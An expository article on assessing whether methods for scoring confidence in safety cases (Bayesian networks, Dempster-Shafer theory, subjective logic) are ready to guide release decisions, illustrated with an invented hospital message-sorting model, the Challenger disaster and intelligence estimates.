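# Judging whether uncertainty quantification methods are ready to inform release decisions

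## What confidence figures are and where they enter a release decision

A release decision is a choice to put a system into service, hold it back, or keep it running. The person who makes it is usually a regulator, a customer or a company executive, who rarely knows that the system is safe. Engineers have long tried to help by supplying a number that indicates how confident that person should be. Any procedure that produces such a number is an uncertainty quantification method. The number may be a score calculated for a written safety argument, a probability that an AI model attaches to its own answer, or the margin of error around a test result.

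In many industries the decision rests on a safety case: a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain took up the idea after a government committee in the 1970s found that detailed safety rules encouraged compliance without thought and were often out of date by the time they took effect, as Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, recount. Operators now had to assess their own risks and show that they had them under control. The offshore oil industry, the railways, defence and carmaking followed. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, compare the result to a case in court, where fingerprints and witnesses count for little until a lawyer explains why they point to guilt. ("Assurance case" is the wider term,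 which also takes in properties such as security and reliability.)

### A small safety case

In this invented example, a hospital wants a language model to sort the messages that patients send through its website. The model marks each message urgent or routine. A nurse reads the urgent ones within fifteen minutes, and the routine ones wait until the next day. The dangerous mistake is marking an urgent message routine, and the hospital will accept this for at most 2% of urgent messages. The model also gives a confidence percentage with each mark, and any message below 90% goes straight to a nurse.

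The top claim of the safety case is that the sorter is safe enough to use on this hospital's messages. Two smaller claims support it. The first is that the model marks no more than 2% of urgent messages as routine. The second is that the model's confidence is usually low when it gets a message wrong, so a nurse sees the message anyway. The evidence comes from a test on 1,000 messages that doctors had judged urgent. The model marked 5 of them as routine, and the hospital recorded the model's confidence each time.

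Argument steps are the reasons for moving from the evidence to the top claim, and much of the doubt is about these steps. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, separate what the evidence measured (5 errors in 1,000) from what it means for the case (the model will miss at most 2% in use). They also state the conditions a step depends on as a separate claim, called a "sideclaim". Here the sideclaim would be that the test messages resemble the ones patients will send. If the test used only messages from adults writing about themselves, and a third of the real senders are parents writing about their children, the count of 5 in 1,000 is still correct but no longer supports the 2% claim.

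Real cases have the same structure and can contain thousands of steps and pieces of evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses an example whose top claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This claim is divided into the claims that the system would give attackers no extra help with conventional cyberattacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones. Standards for aircraft software and car electronics specify how much assurance is enough for a given level of risk. Barrett and colleagues point out that no such standard exists for the most capable AI models, so developers must decide for themselves how much is enough.

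### Three kinds of figure

Rate uncertainty is the range within which the true failure rate or test score may lie, given limited testing. Five errors in 1,000 messages is a rate of 0.5%, but another 1,000 messages might have produced three errors, or nine. The usual exact calculation gives a 95% range of about 0.2% to 1.2%, well below the hospital's limit. This range enters the release decision as evidence, at the lowest level of the safety case.

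Output uncertainty is an estimate of how likely one output is to be wrong. It may come from the model itself or from a monitor, a second system that watches the first. When the sorter marks a message routine with 97% confidence, the implied chance of error is 3%. These figures are used after release, one message at a time, when the 90% threshold determines what a nurse sees. They also matter to the release decision because the second of the two supporting claims depends on them.

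Argument confidence is a number expressing how strongly someone believes that the top claim is true. An assessor who has read the whole case for the sorter might put it at 85%, and that number goes to whoever signs off on the release. Goodenough and colleagues asked whether confidence in a claim measures how likely the claim is to be true or how well justified people are in believing it, and thought nobody had an adequate answer. Bloomfield and Rushby take the first reading. They treat the figure as a subjective probability, which assessors should preferably reach by consensus, and say explicitly that it is a judgement rather than a measurement.

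People easily confuse argument confidence with a probability inside the claim. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who expects sun all day tomorrow and whose sunny forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty. The resulting 95% measures how reliable the forecasting is and is not part of the forecast itself. An argument confidence therefore means little without the exact wording of the claim. On the same evidence, an assessor might be 85% sure that the sorter misses at most 2% of urgent messages, and 99% sure of the much weaker claim that it misses at most 10%.

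A system can do well on one kind of figure and badly on another. Suppose the model was 99% sure about all five of the messages it missed. Its error rate would still be excellent, but the hospital uses the percentages only to decide which messages to hand off to a nurse, and the hand-off would have caught none of the errors.

Or suppose the percentages work well, but the hospital could find only 40 urgent messages to test on, and the model got all 40 right. A model that misses 7% of urgent messages, more than three times the limit, would still get all 40 right about one time in eighteen, so the test is weak evidence against a miss rate that high.

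Suppose a message sorter was tested on many messages and its percentages matched the outcomes, but all the messages came from a hospital other than the one that will use it, with different patients. An assessor then has little reason to believe the top claim, that the sorter is safe to use, however narrow the range around the test result. Conversely, if nurses read every message within fifteen minutes regardless of its mark, the assessor could be very confident of safety even if the sorter's percentages were useless.

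### Chance, ignorance and how to check a figure

Some uncertainty comes from chance in the world (aleatoric), and some comes from gaps in people's knowledge (epistemic). In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter explains the difference with a coin. Before he flips it, his listener gives heads a probability of 50%, which reflects chance. He then flips the coin, looks at it and covers it up. The listener still says 50%, but this now reflects only the listener's ignorance, because the coin has already landed.

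Suppose 3 in every 100 patients who write "tight chest since breakfast" to the hospital are having a heart attack. The message doesn't show which three, so for anyone who has only the message, that uncertainty is aleatoric. If the hospital has seen only twenty such messages, it also cannot tell whether the true figure is 3 in 100 or 10 in 100. That uncertainty is epistemic, and more data would reduce it. Bloomfield and Rushby's examples are how many sensors will fail during a mission (aleatoric) and whether the evidence for some property is really conclusive (epistemic). They say that spending more can reduce both kinds but cannot eliminate them.

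Nobody can check a probability against a single event. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and it rains, that hardly shows that 70% was right. As the Scientific American article puts it, there is no "probability-ometer". But one can gather all the days on which the forecaster said 70% and see whether it rained on about 70% of them. Calibration is this agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out true. If the sorter is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 messages that it marks with 90% confidence should carry the right mark. Calibration is hard to check for argument confidence, because a safety case is one forecast about one system, and the check requires many cases with known outcomes.

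Discrimination is how well confidence scores separate right outputs from wrong ones, whatever their absolute values. A randomly chosen right output will score higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 50% of the time if the scores are no better than chance, and 100% of the time if they separate the two perfectly. Discrimination is different from calibration. A sorter that is right on 95% of messages and always reports 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated overall but has no discrimination, and under the hospital's rule it would never send a message to a nurse for low confidence. A sorter that reports 60% whenever it is right and 55% whenever it is wrong discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, and it would send every message to a nurse.

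Coverage is the share of cases in which the stated range or set contains the true answer. If the hospital repeated its test on 100 fresh batches of messages and calculated a 95% range each time, about 95 of those ranges should contain the true miss rate. High coverage is easy to get on its own, since a range of 0% to 100% always contains the true rate.

### Readiness

A method is ready when there is enough direct evidence to justify giving its output a stated role in a release decision. The same formula might be good enough to help an engineer find the weakest branch of a safety case, where a wrong figure wastes a few hours, but far from good enough to set the pass mark for release. Some proponents limit the role of their own methods. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend their calculation as an additional tool for comparing arguments and weighing cost against confidence, and leave the main judgement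 to logical scrutiny and challenge by critics. Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers hard to obtain for their AI case, though they thought looking for them improved the case.

A sound underlying theory does not make a method ready. Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve methods for scoring safety arguments and found papers that defended a method on the grounds that probability theory is sound. If an argument needs two claims to be true, one held at 90% and the other at 80%, the probability of both is 72% if they are independent, but 80% if the first is true whenever the second is. Both calculations are correct, but an assessor cannot learn from the theory which case applies, or whether anyone had good grounds for the 90%. An appeal to theory would work only if the theory's properties guaranteed accurate results, and Graydon and Holloway found no paper that showed this.

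Graydon and Holloway also put the burden of proof on those who propose the method. A sceptic does not have to show that the number is wrong, and nobody should base a release decision on it without adequate evidence that it is trustworthy. They argue that a numerical method no better than a verbal one may be the riskier of the two, because readers will trust it more. This is their reply to the objection that somebody has to decide anyway and that an unproven number is better than nothing.

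### False precision and vague words

That danger is called the fallacy of overprecision. People trust a number more than its basis justifies because it looks exact. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 when a rubber O-ring seal in one of its booster rockets failed. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the accident commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Management's figure would mean that a shuttle could fly every day for 300 years with one expected loss. Solid-fuel rockets had failed far more often, 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

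People had also put too much trust in smaller numbers. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a depth of a third of its radius. An experiment had shown that a seal failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the design did not allow for any erosion. NASA predicted the damage with a formula in which erosion grew as the 0.58 power of the heat. The exponent was given to two decimal places, though some of the data points behind it lay at twice the fitted curve or at half of it.

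The shuttle flew 133 successful missions and lost two, a loss rate of about 1 in 68. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) calculated in hindsight that the risk had not fallen appreciably over the first 25 flights, which ended with Challenger's. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 22% if the risk is 1 in 100 per flight, and about 1 in 4,000 at management's figure.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite Challenger as a case of managers trusting unjustifiably precise estimates over the engineers' worries. That is fair, but the case is a stronger argument against unsupported estimates than against calculating risks, because the low figures hardly came from a quantitative method. Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that NASA had dropped formal risk analysis during the Apollo programme, after it gave a moon landing less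 than a 5% chance of success and the agency's head feared that the numbers "could do irreparable harm". For the shuttle, one study collected data showing that about 1 booster launch in 40 had failed, but NASA then "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, on engineering judgement. GAO, the congressional auditor, reports that after the accident the National Research Council concluded that NASA relied too much on qualitative assessment, and that the council recommended more quantitative methods.

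Confidence expressed in words can do as much damage. In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, their evaluation of a CIA plan to land a force of Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. They called the logistics "marginal at best" and wrote that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces, but concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". According to *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019), the officer who wrote the phrase meant it as a warning, in the sense that a C is a fair grade. McNamara recalled reading it that way. The commandant of the Marine Corps took it to mean that the plan should work, and the plan's supporters quoted it in their briefings. President Kennedy came to believe that the military had endorsed the invasion, which failed at the Bay of Pigs that April.

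The conclusions the chiefs sent to McNamara contain no percentage, although many retellings say that they had settled on a 30% chance and that somebody turned this into words. Friedman traces the figure of roughly three in ten to an interview with the officer fifteen years later, so he may have remembered it as more definite than it was at the time. The phrase "a fair chance" is clearly ambiguous, though. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports that when the forecasting company Good Judgment asked workshop participants what probability it stood for, their answers ran from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, twice what the officer remembered meaning.

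A number would have prevented that confusion, but people can all give figures on the same scale and still have no agreed way to use them to make a decision. This happened in 2011, when President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%, the agency's deputy director said about 60%, and teams told to be sceptical went as low as 30% or 40%. Friedman reports that nobody in the room knew how to resolve the disagreement or found the discussion helpful. Obama later said that the estimates had "disguised uncertainty".

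## Stating what the method claims and how its number will be used

President Obama's advisers gave him clear numbers that did not help, because nobody had settled beforehand what he should do at 60% or at 95%. A method for scoring safety cases can leave a regulator in the same position. So before calculating anything, an assessor should write down what the method is supposed to achieve, as a claim that evidence could disprove.

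The claim "This method quantifies confidence in safety cases" is too vague to test, since any procedure that outputs a number would satisfy it. Suppose a company offers the hospital a method for scoring the message sorter's safety case, and the assessor gets the company to commit to a more specific claim. Safety assessors who didn't help invent the method will use it on safety cases for software that sorts patient messages. If they approve release only when the score is above 98%, their mistakes will do less harm than those of assessors who review the same cases with a checklist and no score. Someone could test this by giving two groups of assessors the same past cases, with known outcomes, and adding up the harm from each group's mistakes. The claim is false if the group using the method does no better.

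The claim specifies the users because most methods leave many choices to the analyst. Graydon and Holloway found that the twelve methods they reviewed require inputs such as weights, scaling factors and rules for combining evidence, without strict guidelines for choosing them. Good results obtained by a method's inventor are therefore weak evidence that other analysts would get good results. The claim also specifies the kind of system because a worked example may have five steps, while a real safety case may have thousands.

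The claim a proponent makes for a method determines what would refute it. A single counterexample refutes the claim that a method is always trustworthy, and Graydon and Holloway built counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. A proponent can still say that the method does better on average than the alternatives. Worked examples can't confirm that, so Graydon and Holloway ask for controlled experiments or historical studies.

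### What the twelve proposals promised

None of the papers on the twelve methods stated a formal hypothesis, so Graydon and Holloway had to infer the claims from the text. The papers on eight methods presented them as aids to deciding whether a system is safe or secure enough to deploy. (The study's summary gives seven, but its detailed list has eight.) Another method was supposed to help engineers design system architectures quickly, and a tenth was meant to become part of a wider risk analysis eventually. The papers on the last two called for assessing confidence but didn't say how the result would be used.

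Papers on five methods suggested that analysts would judge more accurately with the method than by unaided reason. One of these papers asserted that people are bad at complex inference from uncertain sources, but cited only a computer scientist's paper for this psychological claim. A paper on another method made the same assertion and cited the first. Even if the assertion is true, it shows only that people need help, and the method might still do worse than they do. Unaided reason is also a weak baseline, because regulators can already use structured reviews that involve no numbers. Papers on five methods promised to communicate the safety argument more clearly, but for two of these methods it is unclear what the comparison was.

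The papers on six methods made modest claims. They described work still in development, and one called its method only "a potentially helpful way" towards measuring confidence. The papers on the other six made stronger claims. One concluded that its underlying theory had "reduced the blindness and the subjectivity" of evaluating confidence, but did not explain how to measure blindness.

An early proposal can be forgiven for not stating a hypothesis, but the lack of a decision rule is a more serious problem in a method meant to inform deployment decisions. Graydon and Holloway found that few papers explained precisely how to use the number to make a decision. One proposal came close by comparing the degree of belief in the main claim with the uncertainty about it, but it did not clearly state a procedure either.

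### Getting a threshold from the costs

Graydon and Holloway give the example of a method that outputs 80% confidence. Without a decision rule, a reader cannot tell whether this is too little, just enough, or more than enough to justify putting the system into service. A scientist also cannot tell whether the method worked. Suppose the system later harms someone. The method contributed to a bad decision if the rule was to release above 75%, but its output was correctly too low for release if the rule required more than 98%. With many finished systems, one could check without a decision rule whether about 80% of those scored 80% turned out to be safe, but one still wouldn't know how large an error was tolerable.

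The hospital can derive a release rule from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe sorter carries a loss of 50, in any unit the hospital chooses, holding back a safe one carries a loss of 1, and correct decisions carry no loss. If p is the probability that the sorter is safe, the expected loss is 50 × (1 − p) from releasing it and p from delaying it. Releasing it has the lower expected loss when 50 × (1 − p) is less than p, which means when p is above 50/51, or about 98%.

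In general, the threshold is the harm from wrongful release divided by the sum of the harms from the two mistakes. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and a figure of 80% is well above it. If wrongful release is four times as bad, 80% is exactly the threshold. If it is fifty times as bad, 80% is far too low. The hospital is unlikely to know the ratio exactly, but a rough range helps. For ratios between 20 and 100, the threshold lies between about 95% and 99%.

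The rule also shows how accurate the method has to be. Suppose the method gives the sorter 99%, but only 95% of the systems that it scores at 99% are in fact safe. At 99%, the expected loss is 0.5 from release and 0.99 from delay, so the hospital releases the sorter. At 95%, the expected loss is 2.5 from release and 0.95 from delay, so the hospital should have waited. The error of four percentage points led the hospital to the wrong choice and made the expected loss more than two and a half times as large. But if the method gives 80% when the true figure is 60%, the 20-point error does not change the decision, because the hospital would delay release at either figure.

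Often there is a third option, to investigate further. Suppose another round of testing would add a loss of 0.3, including the short delay, and would reveal with certainty whether the sorter is safe. Immediate release is then the best choice only if 50 × (1 − p) is below 0.3, which means p must be above 99.4%. If p is below 30%, holding the sorter back without testing has the lowest expected loss. Between these values, the hospital should test. Real tests are never so conclusive, but an informative test that adds little loss still raises the probability of safety needed to justify releasing now.

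An organisation should fix the threshold before it sees the score, because a manager who already knows that the score is 96% can easily find reasons why 95% is enough. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) requires this. The organisation sets its own threshold, based on how much is at stake and how much worse one error is than the other, and acts only if confidence exceeds it. This confidence figure can't serve as p in the calculation above. It measures whether the evidence warrants the decision, much as "beyond reasonable doubt" does in court, and Srivastava and Sah say that it is not a probability about the world, so an assessor would have to ask for p separately.

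Whoever is accountable for the decision has to say how much harm release and waiting could each do, because a safety case usually covers only the harm from release. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate description of the decision and its context, full enough for the decision-maker to be accountable for the outcome. Its example is an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. The company could also use that description to record what it would lose by waiting. Developers can even leave unstated which decision a safety case is meant to inform. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers could not tell whether that case had played any part in deploying Gemini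 2.5.

### Probabilities inside and outside the claim

The p in the threshold calculation is the probability that a claim is true, like the weather forecaster's 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this an external probability, and they call a probability stated within the claim itself internal. In some nuclear safety cases, the top claim states an internal probability that a system will fail when it is needed, say at most once in 1,000 demands. The evidence and reasoning in the case have to establish that figure.

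Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish claims by how much probability they contain. A claim can contain none ("the software matches its specification"), make a comparison ("the new system is no less reliable than the old one"), give a figure (the hospital's limit of 2%), or include the confidence as well ("95% confidence that reliability is better than x"). They think external confidence makes sense for all of these except the last, where it seems redundant to them. The hospital example suggests that it isn't always redundant. The test on 1,000 messages supports 95% confidence that the miss rate lies between 0.2% and 1.2%, but an assessor may still doubt that the test messages resemble the real ones. The 95% doesn't include that doubt, so anyone proposing a scoring method should state whether its number is internal or external.

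### Adding doubt about the argument to the risk

Suppose a safety case argues that the chance of a serious accident in a year is one in a million, and the assessor is 95% confident in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two figures with a formula that they take from a 2018 report of the International Atomic Energy Agency:

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

Here P(ok) is the probability that the argument is correct, R(ok) is the risk if it is, and R(not ok) is the risk if it isn't. Say the last of these is one in a hundred. The first term is then 0.95 × 0.000001, or a little under one in a million. The second is 0.05 × 0.01, or 500 in a million. The overall risk is about 1 in 2,000, and doubt about the argument supplies 99.8% of it. Some variations show which figures matter:

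| Confidence in the argument | Risk if the argument is correct | Risk if it is not | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 95% | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 95% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 168,000 |

Making the system ten times safer if the argument holds barely changes the overall risk, while cutting the doubt from 5% to 1% reduces it nearly fivefold. The formula's weakness, shown in the last row, is that the result depends heavily on R(not ok), the risk when the assessor's best argument has failed, and there is usually little evidence about that risk.

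*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same reasoning to catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and particle physics accidents. In its example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening given a flaw, the overall chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. The paper cites an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction.

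Doubt about an argument can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, because a flawed argument may have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this in general. But when the stated risk is one in a billion, practically any other value is higher, so doubt raises the estimate. By the same logic, the correction matters much less for ordinary risks. Suppose the hospital's sorter misses 0.5% of urgent messages if the argument is correct and 5% if it isn't. With 95% confidence in the argument, the overall estimate is about 0.7%, and doubt about the argument accounts for only about a third of it.

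Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so the doubt never goes away. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. Two independent arguments that each have a 5% chance of being wrong would both be wrong 0.25% of the time. But independence is hard to get when the same team writes both arguments from the same test data.

The p in the threshold calculation can also be higher than P(ok), because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Suppose the argument that the sorter is safe has a 95% chance of being correct, and the sorter has a 50% chance of being safe even if the argument is wrong. Then P(ok) is 95%, but p is 97.5%. A method's inventors should say which of the two their number estimates.

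### Strong claims held weakly, weak claims held strongly

A developer can choose how much to claim. Barrett and colleagues contrast a claim that an AI system "does not pose any cyber-risk" with a claim that the probability of harm above a stated number of dollars or lives is no more than a stated percentage. People can have more confidence in the claim about probability, although the claim of no risk would be more reassuring if it were true.

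For systems that either work or fail on each demand, *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) shows how to combine a bound on the probability of failure with doubt about that bound. Suppose an expert says only that the probability of failure is below y, with a chance x of being wrong. In the worst case this allows, the system fails with probability y if the expert is right and fails every time if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then (1 − x) × y + x, which equals x + y − xy. This is the overall-risk formula with R(not ok) set to 1.

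Suppose the requirement is at most one failure in 1,000 demands. An expert who claims exactly that figure must be certain of it, while one who can argue for one in 10,000 must be 99.91% confident. For a requirement of one in 100,000, the confidence must exceed 99.999%, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express that much confidence or be believed if they did. The required confidence is so high mainly because the calculation assumes certain failure if the expert's claim is wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that an expert might instead be able to show that the estimate was wrong by a factor of 100 at most, though this is harder to defend. In that case, 91% confidence in one in 10,000 would be enough to meet the requirement of one in 1,000.

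Assessors already make this trade informally. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, doubts about how the protection system's software had been developed led to a tenfold cut in the reliability claimed for it. Bloomfield and colleagues also asked twelve experts to judge a safety function from a European nuclear research project. Three had strong doubts and gave the system a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands. Their judgements still implied an average failure probability of about one in 100, because they allowed a small chance that the system was much worse.

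The assessor of the hospital's sorter was 85% sure that it misses at most 2% of urgent messages and 99% sure that it misses at most 10%. The worst-case chance of missing the next urgent message is 16.7% using only the first claim, 10.9% using only the second, and 4.1% using both, which is still twice the hospital's limit. Asking for a method's confidence in several versions of the claim is therefore worthwhile, because a single figure leaves out information that the decision-maker could use.

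## Recalculating the figure: how methods score a safety argument

A written claim and a release threshold don't explain how a method turns evidence into a figure such as 80% or 99%. An assessor can find out by recalculating the worked example its inventors published. If the answers agree, the assessor has probably understood the method; otherwise, someone has made a mistake or the publication leaves out a step. Graydon and Holloway began this way so that when a method later gave an implausible result, its supporters could not easily blame them for misusing it.

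### When the example cannot be reproduced

Graydon and Holloway counted ten of the twelve examples as reproduced. Of the other two papers, the one by Guiochet and colleagues had no worked example to recalculate, and the one by Guo had a diagram of the argument but no probabilities. Without the numbers, outsiders can't tell whether a method's instructions are complete, though the method may still be right. An assessor should ask the inventors for the numbers, and stop there if they don't provide them.

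The ten successes were uneven. Hobbs and Lloyd had published figures for all eight pieces of evidence in their example but only one of the tables for combining them, so the reviewers could recalculate one intermediate claim (80.96%) but not the conclusion. Cyra and Górski had not published the functions that convert verbal ratings into numbers. The reviewers matched their results only by using Cyra and Górski's own software, which is a weaker check because any error in the software would appear in both sets of results. Nair and colleagues declined to share their tool, so the reviewers worked out the missing weights themselves and reproduced the published results in a spreadsheet. They also noticed that the paper's rule for turning the results into words always picks the middle of five grades, "Medium", whatever the evidence.

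The results of a method by Duan and colleagues took the most investigation to reproduce. Their paper referred readers to the computer scientist Audun Jøsang for the conversion formulas, but his recent formulas gave 15 where the paper had 8. Duan and colleagues explained that they had used an older version, which they had found first. With the older formulas, every input matched except one, which they agreed should have been 3, not 2. Graydon and Holloway had to use the incorrect 2 to reproduce the final results.

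A summary table by Bloomfield and Rushby gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85 as 0.865. The correct sum is 0.86, and swapping 0.8 and 0.85 would give the printed answer. Errors like this don't refute a method, which may work just as well with correct arithmetic, but they show that publication doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the calculations.

### Bayesian networks

The hospital's safety case for its message sorter is small enough to score by hand. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the sorter misses at most 2% of urgent messages (the miss-rate claim) and 80% confident that its percentages are usually low when it is wrong (the hand-off claim). (Whether anyone can supply such inputs reliably is a separate problem.)

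Five of the twelve methods use Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first. Each node with incoming arrows has a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes it depends on. Software then calculates the remaining probabilities.

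For the sorter, both claims depend on whether the test messages resemble the ones that patients will send. The assessor puts this at 90% and fills in the tables:

| | If the test messages resemble real ones | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Miss-rate claim is true | 98% | 18% |
| Hand-off claim is true | 88% | 8% |

The miss-rate claim then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18, or 90%, and the same method gives 80% for the hand-off claim. The probability that both are true is 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.18 × 0.08, or about 78%. If the claims were independent, it would be 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The network gives a higher figure because the two claims tend to be false together when the test messages are unrepresentative, which leaves more cases where both are true.

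Evidence also updates probabilities against the direction of the arrows. If a trial shows that the hand-off claim is false, the probability that the test messages were representative falls from 90% to 54%. The probability of the miss-rate claim falls from 90% to 61%, even though there is no new direct evidence about the miss rate.

A missing arrow is therefore a substantial assumption. If the assessor leaves out the node for the test messages, the software treats the two claims as independent and returns 72%. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby object to a method by Denney, Pai and Habli that derives the network automatically from the safety case. A safety case records which claims support which, but not which claims are likely to fail together, so a person has to add those links.

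The tables also grow quickly. A node that depends on three yes-or-no nodes needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. One of the twelve methods, by Zhao and colleagues, requires nine input probabilities and a conditional probability table for every step of the argument. A safety case with 1,000 steps would therefore need 9,000 probabilities and 1,000 tables.

Bloomfield and Rushby publish a network of their own, and recalculating it turns up an error. The nodes are the specification, the software, the test outcome and the test oracle, which judges whether each test result is right. According to the printed table, faulty software passes 5% of the time if the oracle is good and 30% of the time if the oracle is bad. Its overall chance of passing must therefore lie between 5% and 30%, but the report gives 33.07%. Recalculating from the printed inputs gives about 14%.

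Replacing the 30% with 85.7%, and taking the oracle probabilities from a later, extended version of the example, exactly reproduces all eight results the report gives for this network. The figure of 85.7% is 30 divided by 35, so perhaps someone entered 30% for passing and 5% for failing, and the modelling software scaled the pair to total 100%. No decision depended on this, since Bloomfield and Rushby say they chose the inputs arbitrarily. But the error makes their tests look much weaker than the printed inputs imply, because faulty software would pass about 86% of the time instead of 30%.

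### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence. Belief theories distinguish these cases by dividing a total of 1 into belief that a claim is true, belief that it is false (disbelief), and an uncommitted remainder (uncertainty). In Dempster–Shafer theory, the oldest of these, a claim also has a plausibility, which is 1 minus the disbelief. For example, a claim with belief 0.7, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.2 has a plausibility of 0.9. Six of the twelve methods use Dempster–Shafer theory or one of its relatives.

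Dempster's rule combines two independent sources of evidence about the same claim. Suppose the hospital's test gives the miss-rate claim belief 0.7, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.2, and a review by outside doctors gives it 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the combinations that favour the claim. Both sources support it (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35), or one supports it while the other is uncommitted (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10). The total is 0.66.
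2. Add up the contradictions, in which one source supports the claim and the other opposes it: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19.
3. Discard the contradictions and scale up the rest: 0.66 / (1 − 0.19) = 0.815.

The same procedure gives 0.111 for disbelief and 0.074 for uncertainty. The input figures come from an example by Ayoub and colleagues, in which the two sources are a fault tree analysis and a set of test results. Graydon and Holloway could not match the published figures for the whole example, apparently because Ayoub and colleagues had carried over a value from another version of it.

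Subjective logic, which Jøsang devised, can calculate the three quantities from counts of evidence. With r favourable observations, s unfavourable ones and a constant W, which is usually 2:

b = r / (r + s + W)

d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

Suppose the hospital runs the sorter alongside its nurses for eight weeks, and the sorter stays within the 2% limit every week. If each week counts as one observation, r is 8 and s is 0. Belief is 8/10, disbelief is 0 and uncertainty is 2/10. After 98 weeks within the limit, belief would be 98/100 and uncertainty 2/100.

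To turn the result into a single probability, the assessor multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate and adds the product to the belief. The base rate is the probability that the assessor would assign without any evidence. With a base rate of 0.5, eight good weeks give 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 90%, and 98 good weeks give 99%.

The constant W determines how fast uncertainty shrinks. If W were 10, eight good weeks would leave an uncertainty of 0.56. The choice of what to count matters more. If the hospital counted the 1,000 urgent messages in its original test, r would be 995, s would be 5 and uncertainty would be only 0.002. But each of those observations records whether the sorter marked one message correctly, and the claim is about its miss rate. If the sorter got 98 out of 98 urgent messages right, the formula would give a belief of 0.98 that it will get the next one right. Under the same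 assumptions, the probability that its miss rate is at most 2% is about 86%, so it would be wrong for an assessor to enter 0.98 as belief in the miss-rate claim.

### Operators for a whole argument

Formulas for single claims don't say how to combine them. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) assigns an operation of subjective logic to every kind of link in a safety case:

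- Multiplication applies when a conclusion needs all of its supporting claims.
- Co-multiplication applies when any one of them would be enough.
- Fusion combines several sources of evidence about the same claim.
- Conditional deduction carries confidence across a link, from a premise to its conclusion.

In the sorter example, eight good weeks give the miss-rate claim belief 0.8, disbelief 0 and uncertainty 0.2. Suppose the hand-off claim held in seven weeks and failed in one, giving it belief 0.7, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.2, which corresponds to a probability of 80%. If the case needs both claims, the main term is the product of their beliefs, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Jøsang's full multiplication formula adds part of the mixed cases, in which one claim has belief and the other is uncertain. With base rates of 0.5, that part is one third, which adds (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7) / 3 = 0.10. The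 result is belief 0.66, disbelief 0.10 and uncertainty 0.24.

The base rate for both claims together is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the single probability is 0.66 + 0.25 × 0.24, or 72%. Multiplying 90% by 80% gives the same result. The theory also lets the reader see how much of the 72% rests on evidence and how much on the starting assumption.

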